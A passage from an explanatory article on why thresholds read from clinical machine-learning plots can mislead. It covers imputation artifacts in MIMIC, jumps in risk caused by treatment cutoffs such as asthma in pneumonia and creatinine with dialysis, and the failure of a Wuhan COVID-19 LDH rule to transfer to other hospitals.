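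The held-out fifth contained 250 observations, or two to three per interval. Some intervals may have been empty, which adds bias because they contain no observations from which to estimate the change. Many clinical datasets are no larger than this, so a jagged ALE curve in a small study isn't good evidence of a threshold. *RHALE* (2023) proposes varying the width of the intervals to balance steadiness against detail.

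### Opposite thresholds that cancel

An average can mislead even when every combination of values is realistic. Suppose a model predicts death from chronic lung disease status and oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin that carries oxygen. For patients without the disease, a saturation below 92% adds 1 to the log-odds of death. For patients with it, a saturation of 92% or higher adds 1, perhaps because some of them have received too much oxygen. The first row of this table shows the change in predicted log-odds as saturation passes 92%. The second row shows the change for a model in which saturation affects the prediction only for patients without the disease.

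| Model | No lung disease | Lung disease | PD curve, half have lung disease | PD curve, a fifth have lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite thresholds | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Threshold in one group | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

If the groups are equal in size and have opposite thresholds, the PD curve is flat, much as in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. If a fifth of the patients have lung disease, the curve drops by 0.6 at 92%. A reader would think that higher saturation means lower risk for everyone, but the model predicts the reverse for patients with lung disease. In the second model, only one group has a threshold, but the PD curve shows one for the whole cohort, and the size of the drop is wrong for both groups.

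ICE curves show both patterns. With opposite thresholds, some curves step down at 92% and the others step up. Subtracting each curve's first value makes them all start at zero, so the steps are easier to see. Coloring the curves by lung disease shows which patients have which threshold. Padmanabhan and colleagues also suggest drawing separate PD curves for groups defined by a second feature. If researchers don't know which groups to compare, they can use methods such as REPID and GADGET, which Heiß and colleagues describe as finding regions of the data where the curves differ less. But the more groups researchers try, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance.

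After Xin and colleagues altered a model, unusual shapes were visible when they plotted every ICE curve, but much less visible when they plotted only the 10th and 90th percentiles.

A PD curve is the average of the ICE curves, so it can't jump at a value where none of them jumps. But when measurements interact, averaging can hide a threshold or make it seem to apply to patients who don't have it. Averaging can also blur thresholds. If each patient's predicted risk jumps at a different saturation between 88% and 96%, the PD curve slopes gradually across that range.

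ALE curves can bend where no ICE curve does. Apley gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every ICE curve is a straight line, and the PD curve is flat. If the features are positively correlated, the ALE curve is a U-shaped parabola that crosses zero one standard deviation on either side of the mean. It bends because observations with a high value of one feature tend to have a high value of the other, so their ICE curves slope upward, while those of observations with low values slope downward. Apley argues that neither the PD curve nor the ALE curve should be read on its own when the interaction is strong.

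*NObSP* (2026) notes that ICE curves inherit PD's extrapolation problem. In the kidney example, the ICE curves of all 500 patients with normal urea jump by 2 at a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL, which looks like a clear threshold for that group. Marking each patient's recorded creatinine on their curve would show that only four of them had values above 1.8 mg/dL, so nearly all the curves are extrapolated beyond that point.

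### Six hundred patients with the same lactate

Doctors often order a test only for patients they are worried about. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients have a lactate measurement, with a mean of 3.0 mmol/L, and that 20% of the measured patients with values near 3.0 die. The other 600 patients looked well, so nobody measured their lactate, and 3% of them die. The researchers fill in 3.0 for all 600. If ten patients really had a lactate of 3.0, the death rate at that value becomes

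$$\frac{600 \times 0.03 + 10 \times 0.20}{610} \approx 3.3\%$$

Suppose researchers fill in missing measurements with the average, 3.0 mmol/L, and risk is 3% at exactly that value but about 20% just below and just above it. A tree ensemble can learn this as a narrow dip. A rule that places the threshold at the steepest rise then puts it just above 3.0, where predicted risk rises from 3% to 20%. A smoother model spreads the dip over neighboring values, so risk appears to start climbing at about 3.0. In both cases, the apparent threshold results from filling in the average.

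### What the gaps did to two hospital datasets

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found such a dip in the oxygenation ratio in MIMIC-II, the measurement with the suspicious drop in risk. They used an explainable boosting machine, which is a type of tree-based GAM. In their data, 60% of the patients had no recorded ratio, and all of these patients had the average of the other 40%, which was 323.6. (Chang and colleagues put the filled-in value at 332.)

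Chen and colleagues explain that clinicians can pinch a fingertip, watch how fast the color returns, and skip the blood test if the patient seems well. The unmeasured patients were therefore mostly healthy, and the model gave a ratio of about 323 the same low risk as ratios above 1,000. That low risk was right for the unmeasured 60% and barely affected the model's accuracy, but it would be too low for a patient with a measured ratio of 323. Correcting the curve by hand wouldn't help, because any single risk at 323 would be wrong for one of the two groups. Chen and colleagues recommend coding missing ratios as a value no real patient can have, such as −1.

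Missing values coded as an impossible number can also create a false threshold. In one dataset of patients with pneumonia, 91% had no recorded heart rate, and the data listed it as zero. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125, presumably because staff recorded only abnormal values. The model filled this gap with a flat line at an elevated risk of 0.22 in log-odds, even though the gap covers ordinary heart rates. It predicted its lowest risk, −0.04, at a heart rate of zero. A reader could easily choose 38 or 125, which are only the limits of what staff recorded, as a clinical threshold. Chen and colleagues report that earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. They corrected the curve by lowering the flat line to the level at zero, which was possible because no patient had a measured heart rate in that range.

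More sophisticated ways of filling gaps did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried MissForest, which uses a random forest to predict each missing value from the patient's other measurements, and a method that averages the values of the most similar patients. Both gave the unmeasured patients lower oxygenation ratios than they probably had. As a result, the predicted risk of sicker patients was too low across ratios from 0 to 800, a much wider range than the dip at 323. Both methods also produced many small spikes in the curve for urea, any of which could be mistaken for a threshold.

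### Plotting measured and unmeasured patients separately

To make such effects visible, Chen and colleagues draw one curve for patients with measured values and another for patients with filled-in values. Before training, they add a constant to every filled-in value so that all of them lie above the measured ones. The model then learns the two groups separately. They subtract the constant when plotting, so both curves appear on the original axis.

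For the oxygenation ratio, the curve for values filled in by MissForest lay far below the curve for measured values. The two curves for urea also differed considerably, which explains the spikes. A researcher looking for a threshold should read it from the measured curve, but that curve describes only the kind of patient doctors choose to test. On a SHAP dependence plot, coloring the dots with filled-in values differently would be enough to distinguish them. This would have helped readers of the hemoglobin plot by Rebuzzi and colleagues, in which more than a quarter of the values were filled in.

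Chen and colleagues also wrote a program to detect spikes at the average used to fill in missing values. It measures how sharply each curve bends at every point, marks the most extreme points (roughly 5%), and checks whether the average is among them. In MIMIC-II it flagged 4 of 13 continuous features, including heart rate, where the researchers had not seen the spike. The share of points it marks is adjustable, so a flag justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the filling did harm.

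Chen and colleagues also check whether unmeasured patients differ from the rest. They give missing values their own code, then test whether the unmeasured group has average risk, as it should if values are missing purely by chance. In simulations where missingness depended on patients' other measurements, their test detected this about 90% of the time, compared with 100% for Little's test, a standard method. When values were missing by chance, Chen and colleagues' test raised a false alarm in 0.5% to 8% of datasets.

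A model could predict which patients in MIMIC-II lacked a sodium or urea measurement with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, so the gaps were not random. Urea was more often missing when a patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors order fewer blood tests for patients who seem well.

Researchers can also leave the gaps unfilled. In *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024) developed a GAM that has a separate term for a missing value and can also adjust the other features' curves when a value is missing. They proved that filling every gap with the correct value can make predictions worse than treating "missing" as its own value, because whether something was measured can itself help predict the outcome.

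XGBoost accepts missing values too, and McTavish and colleagues describe how it learns at each split which branch patients without a value should follow. This avoids giving all unmeasured patients the same number, but they still share a branch with measured patients. For example, if healthy unmeasured patients join the low-lactate branch, they can lower its predicted risk and make the step at that split larger than it is among patients with a lactate measurement.

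## Can a real jump come from treatment instead of disease?

Patients' risk can jump at a value where their disease doesn't change. Suppose doctors start an effective treatment in everyone whose test result passes a round number. Patients just above that number may then die less often than patients just below it, and an accurate model fitted to complete data will show the drop. The threshold is real, because patients' risk does change there, so collecting more data or switching to an ALE plot won't remove it. But the jump comes from the doctors' rule, and a reader who mistakes it for biology could conclude that the sicker patients need less care.

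### A treatment cutoff at 5 mmol/L

Write $u(v)$ for the risk of untreated patients at a test value $v$, $t(v)$ for the risk of treated patients, and $s(v)$ for the share of patients who receive the treatment. If treated and untreated patients at the same value are otherwise alike, the observed risk is

$$r(v) = u(v) - s(v)\,\big[u(v) - t(v)\big]$$

Even if $u$ and $t$ are both smooth, the observed risk jumps wherever the share treated jumps. The size of the jump is the change in that share times the benefit of treatment.

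Suppose the untreated risk of death is 4% per mmol/L of lactate, and an invented treatment has dangers of its own that make the risk 12% at any lactate level. Treatment then helps patients above 3 mmol/L and harms those below. Doctors use 5 mmol/L as their cutoff because it is easy to remember. They might follow it strictly, or they might treat some patients below 5 and leave some above 5 untreated.

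| Lactate (mmol/L) | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Observed risk, strict cutoff | Share treated, loose cutoff | Observed risk, loose cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 15.2% |
| 4.9 | 19.6% | 12% | 19.6% | 47% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 50% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 24% | 12% | 12% | 80% | 14.4% |
| 7 | 28% | 12% | 12% | 100% | 12% |

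With a strict cutoff, risk climbs to almost 20% and then drops to 12% at a lactate of 5 mmol/L. A patient at 7 has a lower risk than one at 4, although the patient at 7 would be in far more danger without treatment. With a loose cutoff, risk peaks just below 5 and then declines without a jump.

The curve's shape also depends on where doctors put the cutoff. If they treated everyone from 3 mmol/L up, the curve would rise to 12% and stay there. A researcher using the plateau rule would report 3 as the value beyond which lactate stops mattering, even though untreated risk keeps rising. If doctors treated from 2 mmol/L, risk would jump from 8% to 12% at that value because treatment would start too early. That jump would look just like the start of a dangerous stage of the disease.

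### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of this problem involves a yes-or-no feature. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

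Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose not to try them on patients, because if the networks had learned the asthma pattern, they could also have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could find its weight for asthma and change it.

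Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom had died, to fit a tree-based GAM with a few interactions. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, effects the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation.

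In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) gives a second reason for the asthma pattern: people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. He reports that the project's doctors proposed both reasons when the team asked them about the rule. Their explanation is very plausible, but it is expert judgment, not a measured effect of treatment, and it doesn't separate the benefit of intensive care from that of arriving early.

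Caruana also points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under current care should use the asthma pattern, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. Researchers can edit a GAM for the hospital's purpose. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows how to set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives patients with asthma average risk, and how to replace a sudden rise in the age curve with a straight line from 81 to 87. But these edits don't recover the untreated risk. Caruana and colleagues write that patients with asthma have a much higher risk than others if they stay out of the hospital, and the size of that difference has to come from outside the model.

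### Round numbers in 78 hospitals

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reason that if treatment cutoffs cause jumps and reversals in risk curves, searching for those shapes may reveal where doctors treat patients too late or too early. They began with pneumonia patients admitted to 78 hospitals in 23 American states between July 1987 and December 1988, apparently the same data in which Caruana and colleagues had found the asthma pattern. They fitted a tree-based GAM to 46 features from the first 48 hours in the hospital and used 100 resamples of the patients to draw error bands.

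They report several unexpected patterns in the risk of death:

- Blood urea nitrogen: risk rises rapidly between 30 and 40 mg/dL, then stays flat up to 80.
- Systolic pressure: risk jumps up as pressure falls below 80 mmHg.
- Creatinine: risk falls above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney failure.
- Medical history: the odds of death are more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

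The urea pattern fits the treatment explanation fairly well. Untreated risk probably keeps rising with urea, so we would expect a plateau if doctors gave effective treatment to patients above some level. Risk rose more gradually in women, between 30 and 50 mg/dL, and Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors followed the cutoff more strictly in men.

The researchers also interpret the jump in risk at a systolic pressure of 80 mmHg as a sign of a treatment protocol, but that explanation fits less well here. Doctors treat very low blood pressure urgently, so patients below 80 should receive more treatment. If that treatment works, risk should drop once pressure falls below 80, but it rises. In the lactate example, risk jumps where treatment begins only if doctors start it too early, which is hard to believe at a pressure of 80. The body's own response to very low pressure could explain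 the jump at least as well.

### Strict cutoffs, loose cutoffs and suspicious peaks

Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases to see which shapes treatment can produce in a curve of observed risk. The treatment could flatten the risk curve, limit the risk, lower the measurement itself or provide a constant benefit, and doctors could follow a cutoff strictly or loosely. The researchers classified the oddities in the eight resulting curves as jumps or reversals of direction.

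As in the lactate table, the curve's shape depends on how strictly doctors follow the cutoff. If they strictly follow a cutoff that is too high, risk builds up below it and drops suddenly at the cutoff. If they follow it loosely, perhaps because they also weigh other information about the patient, the drop spreads out and the curve has a peak. The simulations prove that treatment can produce both the sharp jump and the gradual peak, but other causes can too, and the eight cases don't include any of those.

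Some reversals in a risk curve are normal. Many measurements have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides, so their risk curves are U-shaped. A peak is harder to explain by disease alone, because patients with moderately abnormal values die more often than patients with extremely abnormal ones. Lengerich and colleagues therefore restrict their automated search for reversals to peaks. They test for jumps separately, by comparing each one with a sloping line. The creatinine curve for the pneumonia patients has both a low point, near the normal value of 1 mg/dL, and a peak, near 3.5 mg/dL.

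### Three versions of MIMIC

Lengerich and colleagues next compared risk curves from three versions of the MIMIC intensive-care database, all from the same Boston hospital. They used 24,509 hospitalizations from MIMIC-II, 27,349 from MIMIC-III and 76,540 from MIMIC-IV. For two of the measurements, they also plotted how often patients in MIMIC-IV received certain treatments.

| Feature | Pattern in the risk of death | Change between versions | Matching treatment in MIMIC-IV |
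|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Sharp rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat up to 100 | Large in MIMIC-II, much smaller later | Not reported |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out; increased risk at 80 remains | Not reported |
| Sodium | Rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 | Present in all three | More water and electrolyte replacement from about 150 |
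| Creatinine | Highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Stronger in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III | Continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and again at 6 |

In the sodium curve, patients above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The researchers attribute this to doctors treating severely raised sodium aggressively and undertreating mildly raised sodium. They warn that a hospital using such a model to set priorities could take treatment away from the patients who benefit from it most.

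Risk peaks at a creatinine level of about 3.5 mg/dL, which is a cutoff in two widely used severity scores for intensive care, APACHE II and SOFA. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that continuous dialysis, a slow form of dialysis for unstable patients, has made the highest creatinine levels less deadly, and that it might benefit more patients with moderately raised levels.

The researchers interpret the changes in urea and age as likely improvements in care. That is possible, but a jump could also shrink from one MIMIC version to the next without any change in how doctors treat patients. The researchers kept every feature that was available in at least two versions, so the three models may not adjust for exactly the same things, and Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 that adding or removing features changes the curves of the others. MIMIC-III is also an extension of MIMIC-II, so many of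 the same patients are in both, and a pattern that appears in all three versions does not have three independent confirmations.

### Dialysis and very high creatinine

The treatment records make the explanation more convincing for sodium and creatinine than for the other features, because they show that doctors give more treatment where risk falls, as they must if treatment causes the fall. However, doctors would give more water to patients with higher sodium whether or not it saved lives, so treatment and risk would change together even if the fall in risk had a different cause.

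For creatinine, one such cause is a change in the kind of patient. People on long-term dialysis often have very high creatinine because their kidneys barely work, but this may be normal for them rather than a sign of new illness. Patients with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys have suddenly failed, are often much sicker. *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan and Ostermann, 2013) describes a comparison in which 20.8% of 797 long-term dialysis patients died in intensive care, compared with 54.1% of 1,847 patients who needed dialysis for acute kidney injury.

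A change in the mix of these two groups is enough to make risk fall. Suppose long-term dialysis patients make up 20% of the patients with a creatinine of 4 mg/dL and 70% of those with a creatinine of 8 mg/dL. With the two death rates above, the risk is about 47% at 4 mg/dL and 31% at 8 mg/dL, although all of these patients receive dialysis. A GAM can correct for this only if its other features identify the long-term dialysis patients.

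The gap between the groups isn't always so large. In *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury* (2013), Allegretti, Steele and colleagues followed 863 patients on continuous dialysis at another Boston hospital. The in-hospital death rate was 61% for those with acute kidney injury and 54% for those with long-term kidney failure, a difference that could be due to chance. The mix of patients would matter much less with death rates this close.

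Creatinine can also be misleading within the acute group. Muscle produces it, so a frail patient with little muscle can have a fairly low level despite failing kidneys, and excess fluid dilutes it. Chang, Wu and colleagues (*Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, 2022) studied 1,600 intensive-care patients who received dialysis, none of whom were already on long-term dialysis. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with a creatinine below 4 mg/dL had died, compared with 21.9% of the rest. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, vital signs and laboratory tests, the odds of death were still 77% higher in the low-creatinine group. They found the same pattern in 694 patients from MIMIC-III. Allegretti and colleagues also found lower mortality among acute patients whose creatinine was above 3 mg/dL when continuous dialysis began.

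Since every patient in these two studies received dialysis, differences in who got it can't explain why those with higher creatinine did better. But doctors need some other reason to start dialysis when creatinine is fairly low, such as severe fluid overload, so the low-creatinine patients may have been unusually sick. In the study of 1,600 patients, 54% of the low-creatinine group were on drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 31% of the others. The studies therefore don't rule out a benefit from dialysis in the wider intensive-care population, but they show that risk can fall as creatinine rises for reasons other than dialysis. That makes the peak in MIMIC-IV weak evidence that patients with moderately raised creatinine need more dialysis.

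Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies can establish whether treatment cutoffs cause these patterns. They also note that intensive-care data may not represent other settings, that their model simplifies treatment decisions, and that the records omit many considerations about individual patients. They add that some of the jumps may come from sparse data, though they expect their resampling to reveal where the curves are uncertain. Resampling doesn't always reveal this uncertainty, as the false jumps in Chang and colleagues' blood-pressure simulation showed.

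### Are jumps at round numbers always caused by people?

In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana warned researchers that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects". The warning is useful because doctors, insurers and guideline committees often choose round numbers, while nothing in the body is likely to change at exactly 80 years or 150 mEq/L.

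But almost any jump is near a round number, since every whole number is within 2 of a multiple of 5. Lengerich and colleagues put the change in the pneumonia patients' urea curve at 40 mg/dL in one place and at 35 in another, and either value could pass for a round-number cutoff. In the 2015 pneumonia model, risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the jump at 67 might come from retirement at around 65, through its effects on activity, insurance and access to care. For the jump at 86, they suggested that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they also thought it might be an artifact of the model, because the error bars were wider there.

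Studies of treatment at round ages give mixed results. *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* reports that 50% of American patients aged 79 received chemotherapy, compared with 45% of those aged 80, while surgery and radiation rates didn't differ. Adjusted survival didn't differ either, which is not surprising. Even if chemotherapy prevented 20 deaths per 100 patients treated over some period, treating 5 fewer patients per 100 would add only 1 death per 100. A large jump in risk at 80 would need a much bigger change in treatment, or several treatments that all change at that age.

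*Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 384,200 cardiac arrests in Japan that a family member had witnessed. The family's use of chest compressions, mouth-to-mouth ventilation and defibrillators didn't change suddenly at patient ages 60, 70, 80 or 90. This shows that people don't always act differently at a round age, but it is weak evidence about hospital care because relatives aren't doctors.

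Chang and colleagues attributed the dips in risk near systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225 mmHg in MIMIC-II to treatment, but this explanation is also uncertain. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports changes at the same three pressures in a GAM whose curves come from neural networks, so the steps of decision trees are probably not the only cause. The paper also attributes the changes to treatments that doctors start at these values. But it used the same database, so unusual outcomes among a few patients with very high pressure could have affected both kinds of model. The two papers also share authors, including Caruana and Lengerich, and neither compares the curves with records of who received treatment.

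## Do thresholds hold in other hospitals and populations?

A threshold that appears in all three MIMIC databases may still be peculiar to one hospital's patients, doctors or laboratory. If the threshold comes from the disease, researchers should find it again in patients treated elsewhere. But its value can change even when the disease behaves identically in both places, so a failed replication doesn't prove the first threshold was false.

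### Why the number can move

Patient mix affects zero crossings most directly because they depend on the average patient, as in the lactate example. Zhang and colleagues studied MIMIC-IV patients aged 60 or older with kidney injury from sepsis, and found that SHAP values for age changed sign at 78. *Development and multi-database validation of machine learning models for 28-day mortality prediction* (Xia, Yang and Yang, 2026) used the same database and outcome, death within 28 days, but included adults of any age with both chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. In that study, the sign changed at about 75. The diseases and models also differ, so age mix may explain only part of the difference.

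A different mix of diseases can also change the slope of a curve. *State-Dependent Parameter Relevance in Intensive Care* (Basilakis and Dünser, 2026) reports that mortality in MIMIC-IV rises by 3.5% per degree Celsius in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, and by 19.2% in patients with bleeding in the gut. These estimates are uncertain. The 3.5% rise became a decrease after adjustment for other factors, and Basilakis develops the software that the paper evaluates.

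Under the risk-level rule, a threshold depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose that at two hospitals, each extra 100 U/L of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood, adds 0.5 to the log-odds of death, but better care at the second hospital halves the odds of death at every LDH level. Risk then reaches any chosen level, such as 20%, at an LDH about 139 U/L higher at the second hospital ($\ln 2 / 0.005$). The choice of outcome also shifts the threshold. In one group of COVID-19 patients, *Comparative evaluation of semi-quantitative CT-severity scoring versus serum lactate dehydrogenase* puts the best LDH cutoff at about 400 U/L for critical illness and at 534 U/L for death.

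Local treatment rules can also move a threshold. If a jump in the plot comes from a treatment cutoff, it will shift where doctors use a different cutoff.

Laboratories measure LDH with different methods, which have different normal ranges, so the same blood can give different numbers. A simpler problem is that datasets can use different units. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) uses an Italian dataset with C-reactive protein in mg/dL and Chinese, Dutch and French datasets with it in mg/L, so the same concentration is ten times as large a number in the last three.

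A patient in intensive care may have several blood tests a day, so the researcher has to pick one value or combine them. *Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning* uses each patient's highest and lowest values from the first 24 hours. The median highest blood glucose was 151 mg/dL and the median lowest was 114 mg/dL, for the same patients on the same day in the same laboratory. Xia and colleagues used the first value instead. *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor*, based on a Japanese COVID-19 registry, recommends LDH measured a week after admission. A doctor can't assume that a cutoff for that value also works on the day of admission.

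### A three-test rule from Wuhan

The best-documented failure of a threshold to transfer comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Yan et al., 2020) used data from 375 patients in Wuhan, of whom 174 died. It included a small decision tree for doctors to use at the bedside, with cutoffs for LDH, C-reactive protein and lymphocytes as a percentage of white blood cells. The tree's first split is on LDH, and it predicts death for any patient above 365 U/L.

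These cutoffs did not come from a PD or SHAP plot. They are tree splits that an algorithm chose to separate the patients who died from those who survived. The case is still relevant because the best split also depends on how patients' values are distributed, and because the rule's cutoffs are explicit, so other researchers could test them directly.

Two groups did so in 2021, Quanjel and colleagues with Dutch hospital patients and Dupuis and colleagues with patients in French intensive care. Chatterjee and colleagues later applied the rule to both datasets and to 344 patients from the Wuhan data:

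| Dataset | Patients | Died | Predicted to die | Of these, died | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 344 | 154 (45%) | 182 | 144 (79%) | 86% |
| Netherlands | 305 | 61 (20%) | 200 | 53 (27%) | 49% |
| France | 116 | 42 (36%) | 100 | 39 (39%) | 45% |

(The last three columns are calculated from the paper's AUCs and from two columns headed sensitivity and specificity, which fit those AUCs only if they are really predictive values.)

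Predicting that everyone would survive would have been right for 80% of the Dutch patients and 64% of the French ones. The rule still correctly predicted most of the deaths (53 of 61 in the Netherlands and 39 of 42 in France), but it also predicted death for 60% of the Dutch survivors and 82% of the French survivors.

The Wuhan figures in the table are worse than the original ones. In the original report, 96.9% of the predicted deaths were correct, compared with 79% here, possibly because the two analyses used different blood tests from the same patients' hospital stays.

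### Why it failed in Dutch and French patients

Deaths were rarer in the Netherlands and France than in Wuhan, which alone makes a prediction of death less reliable. In the Wuhan data, the rule flagged 94% of the patients who died and 20% of the survivors. If it had flagged the same shares in the other two countries, 54% of the flagged patients would have died in the Netherlands and 73% in France. The actual figures were 27% and 39%, so the lower death rates explain only part of the failure, and very little of it in France.

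The patients' blood tests explain much of the rest. These are the median values, with survivors first and patients who died second:

| Test | Wuhan | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDH (U/L) | 251 / 558 | 314 / 443 | 389 / 493 |
| C-reactive protein (mg/L) | 19 / 113 | 66 / 107 | 136 / 146 |
| Lymphocytes (%) | 24 / 6 | 15 / 11 | 9 / 9 |

Survivors had more abnormal results in the Netherlands than in Wuhan, and more abnormal results still in France. More than half of the French survivors had an LDH above 365 U/L, compared with fewer than a quarter of those in Wuhan. This makes sense for intensive care, where even patients who recover are very sick when they arrive.

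The gap in test results between survivors and patients who died also shrank. A higher LDH cutoff might have made part of the rule work in the Netherlands, where the two groups' medians were still 129 U/L apart. But in the French data, C-reactive protein and lymphocytes hardly differed between the groups, so no cutoff for either test could have separated them well.

Other lymphocyte cutoffs would have had the same problem. *Identification of risk factors for in-hospital death of COVID*, a study from early in the outbreak, gives a cutoff of 14.7%, with lower values predicting death. At least three quarters of the French survivors and nearly half of the Dutch survivors had values below it.

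Fitting a new model to the same three tests doesn't guarantee better results. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a model that used these tests, age and sex. Its AUC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it. In a second group, the AUC was 0.88 with the earliest blood samples and 0.80 with later ones, and in a third group it was 0.60.

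### The same rule in Chicago

Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, tested the rule on 207 patients admitted to a Chicago hospital between May and August 2020, using the first test results within 24 hours of admission. About 10% of the patients died. The rule gave predictions for only 145 patients, because doctors had not ordered all three tests for the others. Its AUC was 0.69.

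Galanter and colleagues blame the first split. They compare an average LDH of 386 U/L in Chicago with 274 in Wuhan, and note that the rule also did poorly in a London group with an average of 395. The Wuhan average looks too low, since the median was 558 among the patients who died and 251 among the survivors. But their main point doesn't depend on that average. In Chicago, a quarter of the patients had an LDH of 417 or more, so the first split alone predicted death for well over twice as many patients as died.

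The researchers doubt that ethnicity explains the higher LDH, because a study of healthy people in Hawaii found at most minor differences between ethnic groups. They suggest that patients in Chicago may have come to the hospital later in the infection.

Three other models developed on Chinese patients worked well in Chicago, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.89, and all three used LDH. The best was a logistic regression on age, LDH and C-reactive protein from 292 Wuhan patients. Higher LDH seems to have meant higher risk in both cities, even though 365 U/L was a poor cutoff in Chicago. The cutoff may not be the only reason the tree did worse, because the better models also included age, which the tree leaves out, and a yes-or-no rule tends to have a lower AUC than a graded score based on the same information.

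The Wuhan model seemed to perform better in India. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reports that the model correctly predicted death or survival for 88% of 120 patients, but severity for only 65%. An accuracy of 88% is impressive only if deaths were common, because if 12% of patients died, predicting survival for everyone would be just as accurate.

### Accurate models with untested thresholds

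Papers that report SHAP thresholds often include an "external validation", which usually measures how well the model predicts outcomes at another hospital. It may not test the thresholds.

In the sepsis study, for example, researchers trained a random forest on Boston patients from the MIMIC-IV database to predict liver injury after the first day in intensive care. The AUC was 0.867 on held-out patients from that database and 0.862 on 120 patients from a hospital in Nanjing, and the researchers concluded that the model generalizes. They also reported thresholds where SHAP values cross zero, at about 0.75 to 0.80 mg/dL for bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails) and 1.45 for the international normalized ratio (INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots). Both thresholds come from the Boston data, and the researchers did not check whether SHAP values from a model of the Nanjing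 patients would cross zero at the same points.

The bilirubin threshold may well differ in other populations because it lies close to the training patients' median, 0.70 mg/dL. SHAP values are also measured from the model's average prediction, which was 20.1% even though only 5.3% of the training patients developed liver injury, probably because the researchers added synthetic patients with liver injury before training. Liver injury also seems to have been much more common in Nanjing. The paper reports 9 cases among the 120 patients there, but its sensitivity and specificity are consistent with 31.

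An AUC can't show whether a threshold has shifted, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose the Nanjing laboratory's method gave bilirubin results 50% higher for the same blood. If predicted risk rises steadily with bilirubin and depends on nothing else, the model would rank the patients as before, and the AUC would be the same. But a threshold of 0.80 mg/dL in Boston would correspond to 1.20 mg/dL in Nanjing.

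Xia and colleagues likewise tested accuracy but not thresholds in a second database. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.748 on held-out MIMIC-IV patients and 0.800 on 292 patients from eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at many American hospitals. They also list each feature's zero crossings, which they call turning points. For the six measurements with a single turning point, these are the values next to the training patients' medians:

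| Feature | Median | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 73 | 75 |
| Weight (kg) | 79 | 80 |
| Variation in red cell size (%) | 15.5 | 15 |
| Chloride (mEq/L) | 102 | 100 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Anion gap (mEq/L) | 14 | 17 |

Most of these turning points are close to the median patient's values, except the one for the anion gap, which reflects acids in the blood. We would expect this if the turning points mainly describe who was in the database. In that case, a hospital with younger or heavier patients would get different turning points from an equally accurate model.

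To test a threshold in outside patients, researchers need to fit a new model to those patients' outcomes, measure the feature in the same way, and use the same rule to read the threshold off the plot. They also need many patients near the proposed value, and a group of 120 is unlikely to have enough. Redrawing the old model's PD plot with new patients doesn't test the threshold, because the calculation never uses their outcomes. The invented blood-pressure model from the start would still jump at 140 mmHg whichever patients supplied the other features, because the jump is part of the model.

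### The same predictors in two datasets

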